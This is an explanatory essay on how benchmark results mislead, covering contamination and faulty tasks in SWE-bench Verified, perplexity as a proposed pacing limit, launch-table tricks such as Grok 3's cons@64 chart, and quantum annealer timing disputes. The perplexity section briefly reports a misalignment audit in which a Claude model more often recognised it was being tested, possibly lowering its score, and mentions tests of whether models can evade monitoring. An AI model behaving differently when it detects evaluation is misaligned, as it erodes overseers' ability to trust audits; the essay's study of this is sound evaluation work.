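Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train on text from across the web, where test makers post their questions and researchers quote them in papers. Many benchmarks are also drawn from material that was already public. Test makers sometimes add a "canary string", a unique phrase that lets developers find and remove the files that contain it. Developers can't use the string to find copies posted without it.

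New questions can reveal contamination. Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 public questions and 72% on 500 new ones. The 8-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the new questions may simply be harder. To check, the evaluator gives both sets to an older model that finished training before the public set appeared. If the older model drops from 60% to 55%, harder questions account for about 5 of the 8 points. The remaining 3 points have a standard error of about 4, so they are not evidence of contamination. Rewriting the public questions with new names and numbers allows a more sensitive comparison because it keeps the difficulty nearly constant. The surest way to avoid contamination is to use problems without a published answer, as Epoch AI did with its open Erdős problems and First Proof did with unpublished research.

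SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of contamination in a major benchmark. It consists of 500 bug-repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and a repair passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released this version of an older benchmark in August 2024 to track its own models' ability to work autonomously (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). AI developers then began routinely including it in the results tables they published with new models.

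OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added the parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2.

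OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 could change its approach over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much each answer revealed. GPT-5.2-Chat reproduced one repair exactly from a short hint. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

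This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers while it asked the questions, so it might have leaked them, but OpenAI used a second judge to check for that in the strongest cases. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had seen or how many points this added to its score. OpenAI also had something to gain from retiring the test, because Claude Opus 4.5, a rival's model, had matched the record of 80.9%. However, OpenAI presented the evidence against its own model first.

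OpenAI recommended the public part of another test, SWE-bench Pro. When it questioned models about that test, it found some contamination there too, though less often, and no model could recite a complete repair. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on Pro, lower than on Verified. Pro has different tasks, so a model with no contamination might also score far lower on it. The drop alone therefore isn't enough to show that "half the apparent skill was leakage", which is what Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* concluded from it. Separating the two explanations would take the older-model check described above.

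### Tests with errors in them

OpenAI's audit also found flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve reliably in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these tasks, about 82, to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details missing from the task description. One task asked for Python type hints to appear in diagrams, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the tests for one task covered three faults, but its description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

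The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, so a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%.

Yet Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*. To score that high, the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the original repairs or known the projects well enough to guess what their maintainers would call a new function, or the engineers may have been too strict. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is a reason not to treat the last ten points as better programming. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

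Contamination and faulty tasks make each other worse. When a task has an unstated requirement, a model that has memorized the answer passes and one that tries to solve the task fails, so contaminated models gain most on the faulty tasks. An evaluator can test for contamination by planting a few questions with deliberately wrong answers in the key, since a model that gives those answers has probably seen the key.

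Wrong answer keys affect simpler tests too. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects from 2020, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that gave only correct answers would therefore score around 93%. GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2% by 2025, and developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

A model can also pass some tests without solving the problems. MMLU offers four options per question, so guessing earns 25% on average. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest evenly, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-2's 32.4% then corresponds to knowing about 10% of the answers, and GPT-3's 43.9% to about 25%. Coding tests that check only a few inputs have a similar weakness, since a program can return the expected outputs for those inputs without solving the general problem. Reviewers can find such shortcuts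 by reading a sample of the passing answers, including the easy ones. OpenAI's engineers examined tasks that a model had failed, which helps find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient.

### Why developers' own tests are still worth reading

Good tests take money to build and check. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate tasks, a total of more than 5,000 reviews. The later audit took at least 828 more reviews. Few universities could afford this, and OpenAI released the finished benchmark's 500 tasks publicly.

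Developers can also test a model months before outsiders get access, while there is still time to change it, and they have more information about it. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem with "edit_only" by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning and comparing it with what they knew of the model's training. An outsider with only the final scores would have seen an impressive result on 31 very hard tasks.

A developer's test is most credible when the result hurts the developer or outsiders can repeat it, and least credible when the developer chose the test after seeing the scores. Readers usually can't tell when the developer chose it, so a developer that names its benchmarks before training ends deserves more trust than one that names them at launch.

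### Perplexity and the incentive to score badly

Some measurements are available only to developers. Laboratories normally keep secret how well their models predict text, for example, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this measurement for OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026).

Pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, teaches it to predict the next piece of a text. The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to that loss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the next three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each piece from four equally likely options.

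Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it reduces broad ability to one number, does not hit a ceiling as quickly as an exam does, and can be measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

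In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger thezvi broadly welcomed the idea but pointed out that perplexity depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces, so scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. OpenAI had acknowledged that its own figures were based on a small amount of held-out text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the losses of Anthropic's own models and called the measure an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, explains these drawbacks.

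Perplexity is easy to game. A developer wants its score to look good in a launch table, but under a limit on capability it wants the score to look bad so that it can continue its work. It could worsen its perplexity by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. The developer would lose almost nothing, because the finished model could be just as capable after reinforcement learning and no customer pays for low perplexity. Kaplan argued that a developer could lower its score on a broad index such as the ECI only by selling a worse product or by lying, which auditors would be more likely to catch.

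Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. They expect auditors who can read the training code and data to notice anything so crude, but are less sure about changes with an innocent explanation, such as a new training objective. They still favour the proposal as a start.

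Kaplan's other objections concern reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the ECI and set the results beside OpenAI's published losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this loophole for open-weight models. With perplexity held constant, these models improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading laboratories' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

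Kaplan also feared that a cap would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. In an automated audit of four Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary.

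The objection about gaming is sound, but developers can lower their ECI scores more easily than Kaplan suggests. 机器之心 noted that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configuration. A developer that wanted a lower score could test its own model in a weaker configuration and truthfully say so. Kaplan proposed keeping perplexity as an early warning and adding an index of finished models' abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how far AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the results. This combination is harder to manipulate than any single number, provided the evaluators also choose the test configurations.

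### Reading a launch table

1. Match the model name in every row and footnote to the version customers can use. Words such as "experimental", "preview" and "custom" need an explanation.
2. Put the table beside the developer's previous one and its rivals' latest. Ask about each benchmark that has disappeared. A test may have gone because it was worn out, like MMLU, or because the new model did badly.
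3. Ask how many versions the developer tested and how it chose among them. If the versions were about equally good, the best of ten owes about 1.5 standard errors to luck, and the best of 27 about two.
4. Compare the date of the test with the date the model's training data ends. For an older test, look for a score on newer or rewritten questions, with an older model as a control.
5. Find a second test of the same skill with a different format and grader. A lead that appears on only one of them may come from tuning.
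6. Look up the test's known error rate and work out the highest honest score. Above that level, more points are a reason to suspect memorisation.
7. Read some of the answers that passed as well as some that failed. If the developer will not release any, give the row less weight.
8. Check who ran the rivals' models and with which settings, tools and number of attempts.
9. Work out whether the developer benefits from a high number or a low one. In a launch table it is nearly always a high one, but a safety limit can reverse that.

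## Matching time, computing power and number of attempts

An annealer returns an answer in 20 microseconds, but on a hard problem most of its answers are wrong. A slower program that is right more often may still find the best answer sooner. To compare the two, physicists work out how many runs each needs to very probably find it, then multiply that number by the time one run takes.

### Time to solution

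Let s be the chance that one run finds the best answer. The chance that R independent runs all miss it is (1 − s)ᴿ. A user who wants to succeed at least once with probability p needs this to be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives

R = ⌈log(1 − p) / log(1 − s)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If each run lasts a time t, the time to solution is R × t. For a success rate of 5% and a target of 99%, the formula gives 89.8, so the user needs 90 runs. At 20 µs each, they take 1.8 milliseconds (ms).

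| Success rate per run | Runs needed for 99% | Time at 20 µs a run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.14 ms |
| 5% | 90 | 1.8 ms |
| 1% | 459 | 9.2 ms |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 92 ms |

Averaging success rates before using the formula is a mistake, because the number of runs needed rises steeply as the success rate falls. Suppose three problems have success rates of 50%, 5% and 0.1%. Their average, 18.4%, gives 23 runs, after which the hardest problem would still be unsolved 98% of the time. Rønnow and colleagues calculated R for each problem separately and then looked at the whole range of times. They gave most weight to the hardest problems because the median can hide how long those take. In this example the median time is 1.8 ms, but the hardest problem takes 92 ms. The median can also hide failures. Some of the hardest large problems would have taken the D-Wave Two more runs than the team gave it,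 which was at least 32,000.

### How a minimum run time flatters a machine

Short runs usually fail, and long runs usually succeed but use more computing time, so the best length is somewhere in between. It normally increases with the size of the problem. A machine with a minimum run time may therefore be unable to use the best length on small problems.

Suppose a machine's shortest possible run is 20 µs. It solves a small problem in one run, although six runs of 1 µs would be enough if the machine allowed them. A large problem takes 90 runs of 20 µs, or 1.8 ms, which is 90 times the 20 µs spent on the small problem but 300 times the 6 µs that problem needed. The minimum run time makes the small problem look harder than it is, so the growth in time looks slower, and anyone who extends the trend to larger machines will be too optimistic.

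In 2013 the blog Next Big Future extended such a trend and predicted that a 512-qubit D-Wave machine would be ten billion times faster than a classical computer. Matthias Troyer explained to Aaronson that the machine's solving time appeared to grow slowly because it had been run too slowly on small problems. When it was run at the right speed, the difference in growth rate disappeared and simulated annealing (SA) kept its constant lead.

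Daniel Lidar raised the same point in December 2015 about Google's tunnelling test, because the D-Wave 2X also had a 20 µs minimum. He told Aaronson that correcting for it would reduce the machine's predicted lead over SA on problems larger than anyone had tested, though he did not know by how much. The correction does not affect the roughly 10⁸-fold lead that Google had measured at 945 qubits. Lidar stressed that he was not criticising Google's paper, which mentions the minimum.

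Rønnow and colleagues reproduced the effect in software, where they could choose any run length. With both programs at their best run lengths, quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) became slower relative to SA as problems grew. When they fixed QMC's runs at 10,000 steps, far too many for small problems, QMC appeared to become faster relative to SA. On the D-Wave Two itself, lengthening runs beyond the 20 µs minimum increased the time to solution at every problem size they tried, so the best run length was always below that minimum.

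This error can only make a machine's scaling look better than it is. If the machine still scales worse than its rival, that result is still valid, provided the best run length grows with problem size, but an apparent advantage may be an artefact. According to *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing*, all earlier studies of an annealer's scaling had this limitation. On the paper's "gadget" problems, the best run length was 50 µs for a typical problem of the largest size, compared with the 2000Q's minimum of 5 µs, but the method still worked only on the larger problems.

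Munoz Bauza and Lidar's machine could not do runs shorter than 0.5 µs, so they dropped every problem size for which they could not show statistically that the best run length was longer than that. As a result, their finding for answers within 1.25% of the optimum is based on only three problem sizes, and they reported no scaling for their error-corrected method on looser targets.

### Hardware that grows with the problem

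A 64-variable problem uses only 64 of the qubits on a 512-qubit quantum annealer, while a 512-variable problem uses them all. An ordinary processor works at full capacity on both. The annealer therefore applies more hardware as problems grow, so its speed relative to the processor would improve even if quantum effects contributed nothing.

Suppose simulated annealing (SA) needs twice as many passes through the variables for a problem with 512 variables as for one with 64. Each pass takes a single processor eight times as long, so the total time rises 16-fold. If the quantum annealer's time only doubles, the ratio of classical to quantum time rises eightfold. But a classical chip with one small processor per variable would also have taken only twice as long. Rønnow and colleagues correct for this by dividing the ratio by N, the number of variables. In this example N also rises eightfold, so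 the adjusted ratio shows no gain.

Filling the idle qubits leads to the same correction. Eight copies of the 64-variable problem fit on the chip, so if one copy takes 90 runs, eight copies side by side take only 12. The correction matters when someone extrapolates a trend from several problem sizes, but a buyer comparing two machines on problems of one size can ignore it.

### Annealing time and waiting time

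Pure annealing time counts only the runs themselves. Wall-clock time also includes loading the problem, cooling the chip and reading out the answers. On the D-Wave Two, loading a 503-variable problem took 16.6 ms, and each run took 90.5 µs with readout, of which 20 µs was annealing. The team often loaded a problem in 16 different encodings, reversing the meaning of +1 and −1 on some of the qubits, to average out errors of about 5% in the weights. For the same 90 runs, this gives three different times:

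| What the clock includes | Time |
|---|---|
| Annealing only | 1.8 ms |
| Annealing, readout and one loading | 24.7 ms |
| Annealing, readout and 16 loadings | 274 ms |

Wall-clock time matters to a customer, who has to wait for the whole process. A physicist who wants to know how future chips will behave has some reason to prefer annealing time, because engineers can shorten the loading. Wall-clock time can also be the easier test, because a large constant overhead can hide exponential growth. An eight-variable problem that needed a single run would have taken 14.8 ms, nearly all of it loading. The 503-variable problem, with a single loading, takes 1.7 times as much wall-clock time but 90 times as much annealing time.

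Munoz Bauza and Lidar left out programming and readout times, arguing that these vary between generations of hardware and obscure the scaling. Readout alone could take 200 µs per run, 400 times as long as the shortest anneal. Pawłowski and colleagues objected that the user enters the annealing time beforehand and the machine does not report how long the anneal really took. They also found that the overheads on current annealers are far larger than any difference in annealing time between small and large problems, so wall-clock times are not a reliable measure of scaling.

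The objection is sound, but it leaves the annealer's scaling unknown rather than showing that it is bad. Annealing time can support a claim about the physics of the chip, but a claim about how fast the chip delivers answers needs the full time. Pawłowski and colleagues avoided this difficulty for their own classical method by testing it on up to 38,320 variables, where overhead hardly mattered and both ways of timing gave similar exponents. Running the same test on an annealer would require at least 150,000 qubits.

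### D-Wave moves the finish line

By 2015, the best answers took a long time to find. On one class of random problems, Alex Selby's solver took about 0.1 seconds for problems sized to the D-Wave One, 15 seconds for the D-Wave Two and 17 minutes for the D-Wave 2X, without proving that its answers were the best. In *Benchmarking a quantum annealing processor with the time-to-target metric* (2015), King, Yarkoni and colleagues at D-Wave proposed timing how long solvers take to reach a good answer instead. They drew 50,000 answers to each problem from the D-Wave 2X, ranked them from best to worst and used the 50th as the target. They also set easier targets at the 500th and 5,000th. Time-to-target is the average time a solver takes to match or beat the target.

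The tests covered six classes of problem that matched the D-Wave chip's wiring, with up to 1,097 variables. Measured from start to finish, the machine was 2 to 15 times faster than the best rival on the largest problems in five of the classes. In the sixth, with weights of +1 and −1, a simulated annealing program that handles 64 copies at once was faster. When only annealing time was counted, the machine was 8 to 600 times faster in all six. Ars Technica's *D-Wave unveils new quantum computing benchmark (and it's fast)* (2015) reported the speedup as "two to 600 times", which combines the low end of the start-to-finish range with the high end of the annealing-only range.

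There were good reasons for the change. A firm planning deliveries wants a good plan quickly and seldom needs proof that no better one exists. Small errors in the chip's weights can also make the second-best answer look like the best, which matters less when the goal is to reach a target. The team chose each rival's best settings for each problem after seeing the results, but left the D-Wave 2X on its defaults. The Ars Technica writer at first suspected the common trick of inventing a benchmark in order to win it, but agreed with the paper after reading it.

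Critics reasonably objected that the rival programs ran on a single thread, although ordinary computers have several cores. Physics Today's *D-Wave quantum computer appears to run faster than classical model* (2015) repeated this objection from New Scientist, along with the point that quickly finding an answer of equivalent quality is not the same as finding the best one. Aaronson, in *D-Wave Open Thread*, added that the problems were still on the machine's "home turf" and that tunnelling might have had nothing to do with the result. King and colleagues had said that they were not addressing quantum speedup, and they called multi-core software the real next question. If eight cores shared the work perfectly, a 15-fold lead would shrink to less than twofold, and a twofold lead would disappear, leaving the classical software ahead.

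A more serious weakness is that the D-Wave 2X's own answers set the target. The machine needs at most 1,000 samples on average to match the 50th best of its own 50,000 answers, however poor those answers are. If its answers got worse on larger problems, the target would become easier for every solver and the results would not show the decline. A fairer comparison would add a second run with targets drawn from a rival's answers.

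Time-to-epsilon, the measure Munoz Bauza and Lidar used, avoids this by setting the target within a fixed percentage of the true optimum. The measure still requires finding that optimum and choosing the percentage. In their study, the annealer scaled better only for the looser targets. *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* (2026) calls time-to-epsilon a "problematic metric" because reliable results take great care and a lot of computing.

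### Sixty-four tries by an AI model

The same formula works for AI models. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its tries, the chance that it fails 64 times in a row is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%, so it has about a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. But the user then has 64 answers, about six of them right, and needs some way to identify a right one.

An annealer's user can easily pick the best of several answers by calculating each one's objective value and keeping the lowest. A mathematician with a computer-checkable proof or a programmer with a good set of tests can do much the same. For legal advice or a medical diagnosis, checking an answer may take an expert as long as writing one.

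Suppose model A succeeds on 10% of tries at $2 each, and model B on 40% at $10 each. To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, A needs 44 tries and B needs 10. If checking the answers is free, A is cheaper, at $88 compared with $100. But if a person spends $5 worth of time checking each answer, A costs $308, about twice as much as B at $150.

The formula also has to be applied to each problem separately. A model that scores 10% on a benchmark might solve every problem on a tenth of its tries, and 64 tries would then solve nearly all of them. But 64 tries would add nothing if the model always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

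Majority voting needs no checker. The model answers the question 64 times and submits its most common answer, which developers call cons@64, for consensus. A score from a single try is called pass@1. Voting helps when the right answer is the model's most frequent one, even if it appears less than half the time, and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake. On a made-up exam of 30 questions, the three ways of scoring might give:

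| Questions | One try | Most common of 64 | At least one right in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy ones | always right | right | right |
| 8 on which wrong answers vary | right half the time | almost always right | almost always right |
| 1 with a tempting wrong answer | right 10% of the time | almost always wrong | right 99.9% of the time |
| 1 beyond the model | never right | wrong | wrong |
| **Expected score** | **80%** | **93%** | **97%** |

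### The Grok 3 chart

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced in February 2025 that its new model Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The launch chart set scores of this kind beside a single-try score for OpenAI's o3-mini. An OpenAI employee objected. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures on both measures:

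| Model | One try | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | not on the chart |

With one try each, o3-mini beat both of xAI's models. The two measures rank xAI's own models in opposite orders. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's own practice. That may explain the chart, but a fair one would have included o3-mini's score from 64 votes or shown only single tries.

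The gap was also small. Each AIME paper has 15 questions and there are two papers a year, so the 6.7 points between 93.3% and 86.6% equal one question out of 15, or two out of the year's 30. A TechCrunch article that Kowatek reposted said the truth was "somewhere in between" the two companies' accounts. It also cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that nobody outside the companies knew how much computing, or money, each model had needed for its best score. Generating 64 full answers takes roughly 64 times as much computing as generating one.

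### Budgets, tools and effort settings

OpenAI's o3 shows how far a demonstration can differ from the product. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed the model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported scores of 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. The foundation first estimated that the six-sample setting cost about $20 a puzzle, and later raised the estimate to about $200. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort, at a small fraction of the cost.

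The December score was genuine, but anyone who bought o3 expecting that performance would have been disappointed. The best models have since reached 99% on the original ARC-AGI and 96% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, according to Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, a page that compares models across many tests.

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the number of attempts. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 25.4% on that test by itself, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents working together. A rival model that scored 35% would beat the first result but not the other two, so a developer could change the outcome by choosing which result to compare.

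Launch tables still mix scores from different test conditions. *The table was honest* (2026), an anonymous blog post from Onyx Digital Intelligence, examined xAI's table for Grok 4.6. The table gives the effort setting of xAI's own models, but a footnote describes the rivals' scores as "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Using the best available scores favors the rivals, and they had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. But those scores may come from different harnesses and budgets, so a gap of a few points on any row could have several causes.

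Epoch AI handled this better in its test of GPT-6 Astra on open Erdős problems, where it reported the capped single attempts separately from the costlier extra ones. The extra attempts raised the number of problems solved from two to five, but the total bill averaged over $3,200 for each of the 68 problems. *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows models' scores alongside their cost and time per task, which makes it easier to spot a lead that a developer has gained through extra computing.

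### What a comparison should state

Every comparison should give the following for both sides. If an announcement gives an item only for the vendor's system, the missing information about the rival is the first thing to ask about.

| Item | For an annealer | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | chip, run length, number of encodings | released or preview model, effort setting, harness and tools |
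| What counts as success | the best answer, or one within a stated distance of it | one try, majority vote, or at least one right answer |
| Who picks the answer | the user, by adding up the costs | a program, another model or a person |
| Attempts | number of runs, and whether the run length is the best one for each size | number of tries, and the limit on each |
| Time | annealing alone, and start to finish | elapsed time, and total computing across parallel tries |
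| Hardware | qubits in use and idle; the rival's cores or graphics processors | number and type of processors, if the developer discloses them |
| Cost | per solved problem, counting failed runs | per task, counting failed tries and checking |
| Spread | median, hardest 1%, and share never solved | variation between repeated tests, and share never solved |

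## Replicating a quantum claim: the dispute over D-Wave's 2025 result

In March 2025 D-Wave claimed to have beaten classical computers at simulating a magnet during an anneal too fast for the magnet to settle. Its earlier tests had involved finding the lowest-energy setting of an Ising problem. King, Nocera and colleagues published the work in *Science* as *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* (2025). Andrew King of D-Wave said in a company interview, *quantum computing for computational advantage*, that for some of the simulations the best classical approach would take "almost a million years", compared with a few minutes on the annealer. The UBC Quantum Matter Institute, a partner institute in Vancouver, applied the figure to "the most complex simulation" in its news item *research achieves major milestone in quantum annealing*, and named the classical machine as Frontier,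 a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The anneals lasted between 7 and 40 nanoseconds (ns), at least 500 times less than the 20-microsecond runs of the earlier tests. During an anneal the magnet crosses a phase transition, beyond which its spins (the two-valued variables) freeze into a disordered pattern. In a fast anneal they lag behind, so the final reading is random, with probabilities that quantum mechanics determines. The task is to produce readings with the right probabilities. King and colleagues did this on four main types of lattice:

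- a square grid rolled into a cylinder, with up to 324 qubits;
- a diamond lattice, in which each spin has four neighbours in three dimensions, with up to 567 qubits;
- a cubic lattice with a tightly linked pair of qubits at each site, with up to 432 qubits;
- a "biclique", two groups of such pairs in which every pair in one group connects to every pair in the other, with up to 96 qubits.

They used two types of coupling between neighbours: random multiples of 1/128 between −1 and +1 ("fine couplings"), and couplings of exactly +1 or −1. Correlations spread through the lattice faster with the ±1 couplings, which makes the simulation harder for most classical methods.

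### How to get a million years from a 54-qubit run

A full description of 54 qubits takes 2⁵⁴ numbers, about 18 quadrillion. Physicists compress this list with tensor networks, sets of small linked tables that together approximate it. The oldest and best understood type, the matrix product state, links the tables in a chain. The size of each link, called its "bond dimension", limits how much entanglement the chain can represent.

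A chain suits a line of spins but not a solid block. If the chain winds through a cube, its middle link has to carry all the entanglement between the two halves of the cube. That entanglement grows with the area of the boundary between the halves, and the required bond dimension grows exponentially with the entanglement. Doubling the side of a cube quadruples the area, so if a bond dimension of 60 is enough for a small cube, a cube twice as wide needs about 60⁴, or 13 million.

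King and colleagues measured what bond dimension the chain needed to match the annealer's accuracy on small lattices, then extended the trend. With the numbers in their 2024 preprint, the calculation for the largest cubic lattice and a 20 ns anneal runs roughly as follows:

1. A 54-qubit simulation of a 7 ns anneal with a bond dimension of 724 takes about 70,000 seconds on one graphics processor.
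2. Running time grows with the cube of the bond dimension. The large lattice needs about 10 million, which is 13,800 times as much, so the time rises by a factor of 2.6 trillion.
3. Eight times as many qubits and an anneal nearly three times as long add a factor of 23. The total is about 4 × 10¹⁸ processor-seconds.
4. At its peak speed, Frontier is equivalent to about 121,000 of these processors. If they shared the work perfectly, they would need 1.1 million years.

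The simulation would also need about 26 times as much storage as Frontier has. King and colleagues thought that better software could cut the time by a factor of ten, which would still leave 100,000 years. A twofold error in the estimated bond dimension would change the time eightfold. The exact time is therefore uncertain, but the simulation would be impractical with this method either way.

The figure is much less informative about other methods. For the largest diamond lattice, the preprint estimates a bond dimension of 10¹¹, and the same arithmetic gives about 10¹⁸ years. Yet the diamond lattice later turned out to be the easiest of the four for at least one other classical method. An extrapolated running time measures how badly one algorithm suits a problem, so readers should always note which algorithm it refers to. King and colleagues had also tried two-dimensional tensor networks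 and neural networks, but could not extract a reliable trend because these methods failed on fairly small problems.

### Checking answers that nobody can calculate

On small lattices, matrix product states give essentially exact answers. King and colleagues compared these with the annealer's by looking at pairs of spins. A pair's correlation is +1 if the two spins always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if they are unrelated. The error measure is

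ε = √( Σ(c − c₀)² / Σc₀² )

where c is the measured correlation, c₀ is the exact one and the sums run over all pairs. If two pairs have exact correlations of 0.80 and −0.60 and the machine gives 0.76 and −0.57, the error is 5%. The annealer's errors were typically a few per cent. A related measure of the overall order in the magnet differed from the exact value by a median of 1%.

Larger lattices have no exact answer to compare with, so the researchers checked the results against a scaling law from the theory of phase transitions. A slower anneal gives correlations more time to spread, and the law predicts that a lattice with twice the side length needs an anneal 2^μ times as long to reach the same stage. The exponent μ depends on the type of lattice, not its details. For a cubic lattice, μ is about 2.85, so doubling the side length requires an anneal about seven times as long.

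To measure μ, the researchers computed the Binder cumulant at many system sizes and annealing times. This quantity combines the correlations between pairs of spins with those among groups of four. The researchers then looked for the value of μ that made all the results fall on one curve.

| Lattice | μ from the annealer | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.83 ± 0.24 | 3.17 ± 0.41 |
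| Cubic | 2.72 ± 0.16 | 2.85 ± 0.21 |
| Diamond | 2.96 ± 0.39 | 2.85 |
| Biclique | 6.3 ± 0.9 | 6 |

The test has some power to tell models apart, since King and colleagues report that simulated annealing and the rotating-magnet models from the earlier dispute could not imitate the annealer's dynamics. But a machine that made every correlation 10% too weak could still produce the right exponent. The biclique result is also less precise than it looks, because it uses every size. With only the three largest sizes, the estimate was 6.9, with an uncertainty of at least 4.9.

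According to the preprint, a classical rival would have to match the annealer's accuracy on every model for which exact answers existed, and reproduce the scaling up to the largest sizes. Publishing that standard before any challenge arrived was good practice. The standard also favours D-Wave, because a single unmatched case would be enough to sustain the claim that some simulations are beyond classical computers.

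### The Flatiron Institute's tensor networks

The first challenge appeared as a preprint in the same month as the *Science* paper. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) gave each spin its own table and linked the tables in the same pattern as the lattice. Most of the team worked at the Flatiron Institute in New York, and some had earlier used a similar method to simulate a 2023 IBM quantum experiment.

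Networks of this shape avoid the chain's bottleneck, but they take a lot of computation to use because updating one table properly means taking account of all the others. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at a company that specialises in tensor networks, puts the computation for a square lattice at up to the thirteenth power of the bond dimension. Doubling the bond dimension can therefore multiply the computation by 8,192.

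The Flatiron team got round this with belief propagation, an algorithm from the 1980s. It replaces the rest of the network with a short summary on each link. The program calculates each summary from the neighbouring ones and repeats this until they stop changing. The final summaries are exact if the network has no loops, but in a real lattice an influence can travel around a loop back to where it started, so the program partly counts it twice.

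Tindall and colleagues accepted this error during the anneal so they could keep much larger tables. At the end, they calculated the correlations with more careful methods. For the diamond lattice, they added corrections for loops of six links and then eight. Tindall ran many of the first calculations on a laptop, according to the Simons Foundation, which funds the institute.

They tested the method on the same 20 random problems per lattice that D-Wave had used. Its errors were lower than the annealer's on cylinders and diamond lattices, and about the same on cubic lattices with up to 54 qubits. For a fixed annealing time, the computation required grew only in proportion to the number of qubits.

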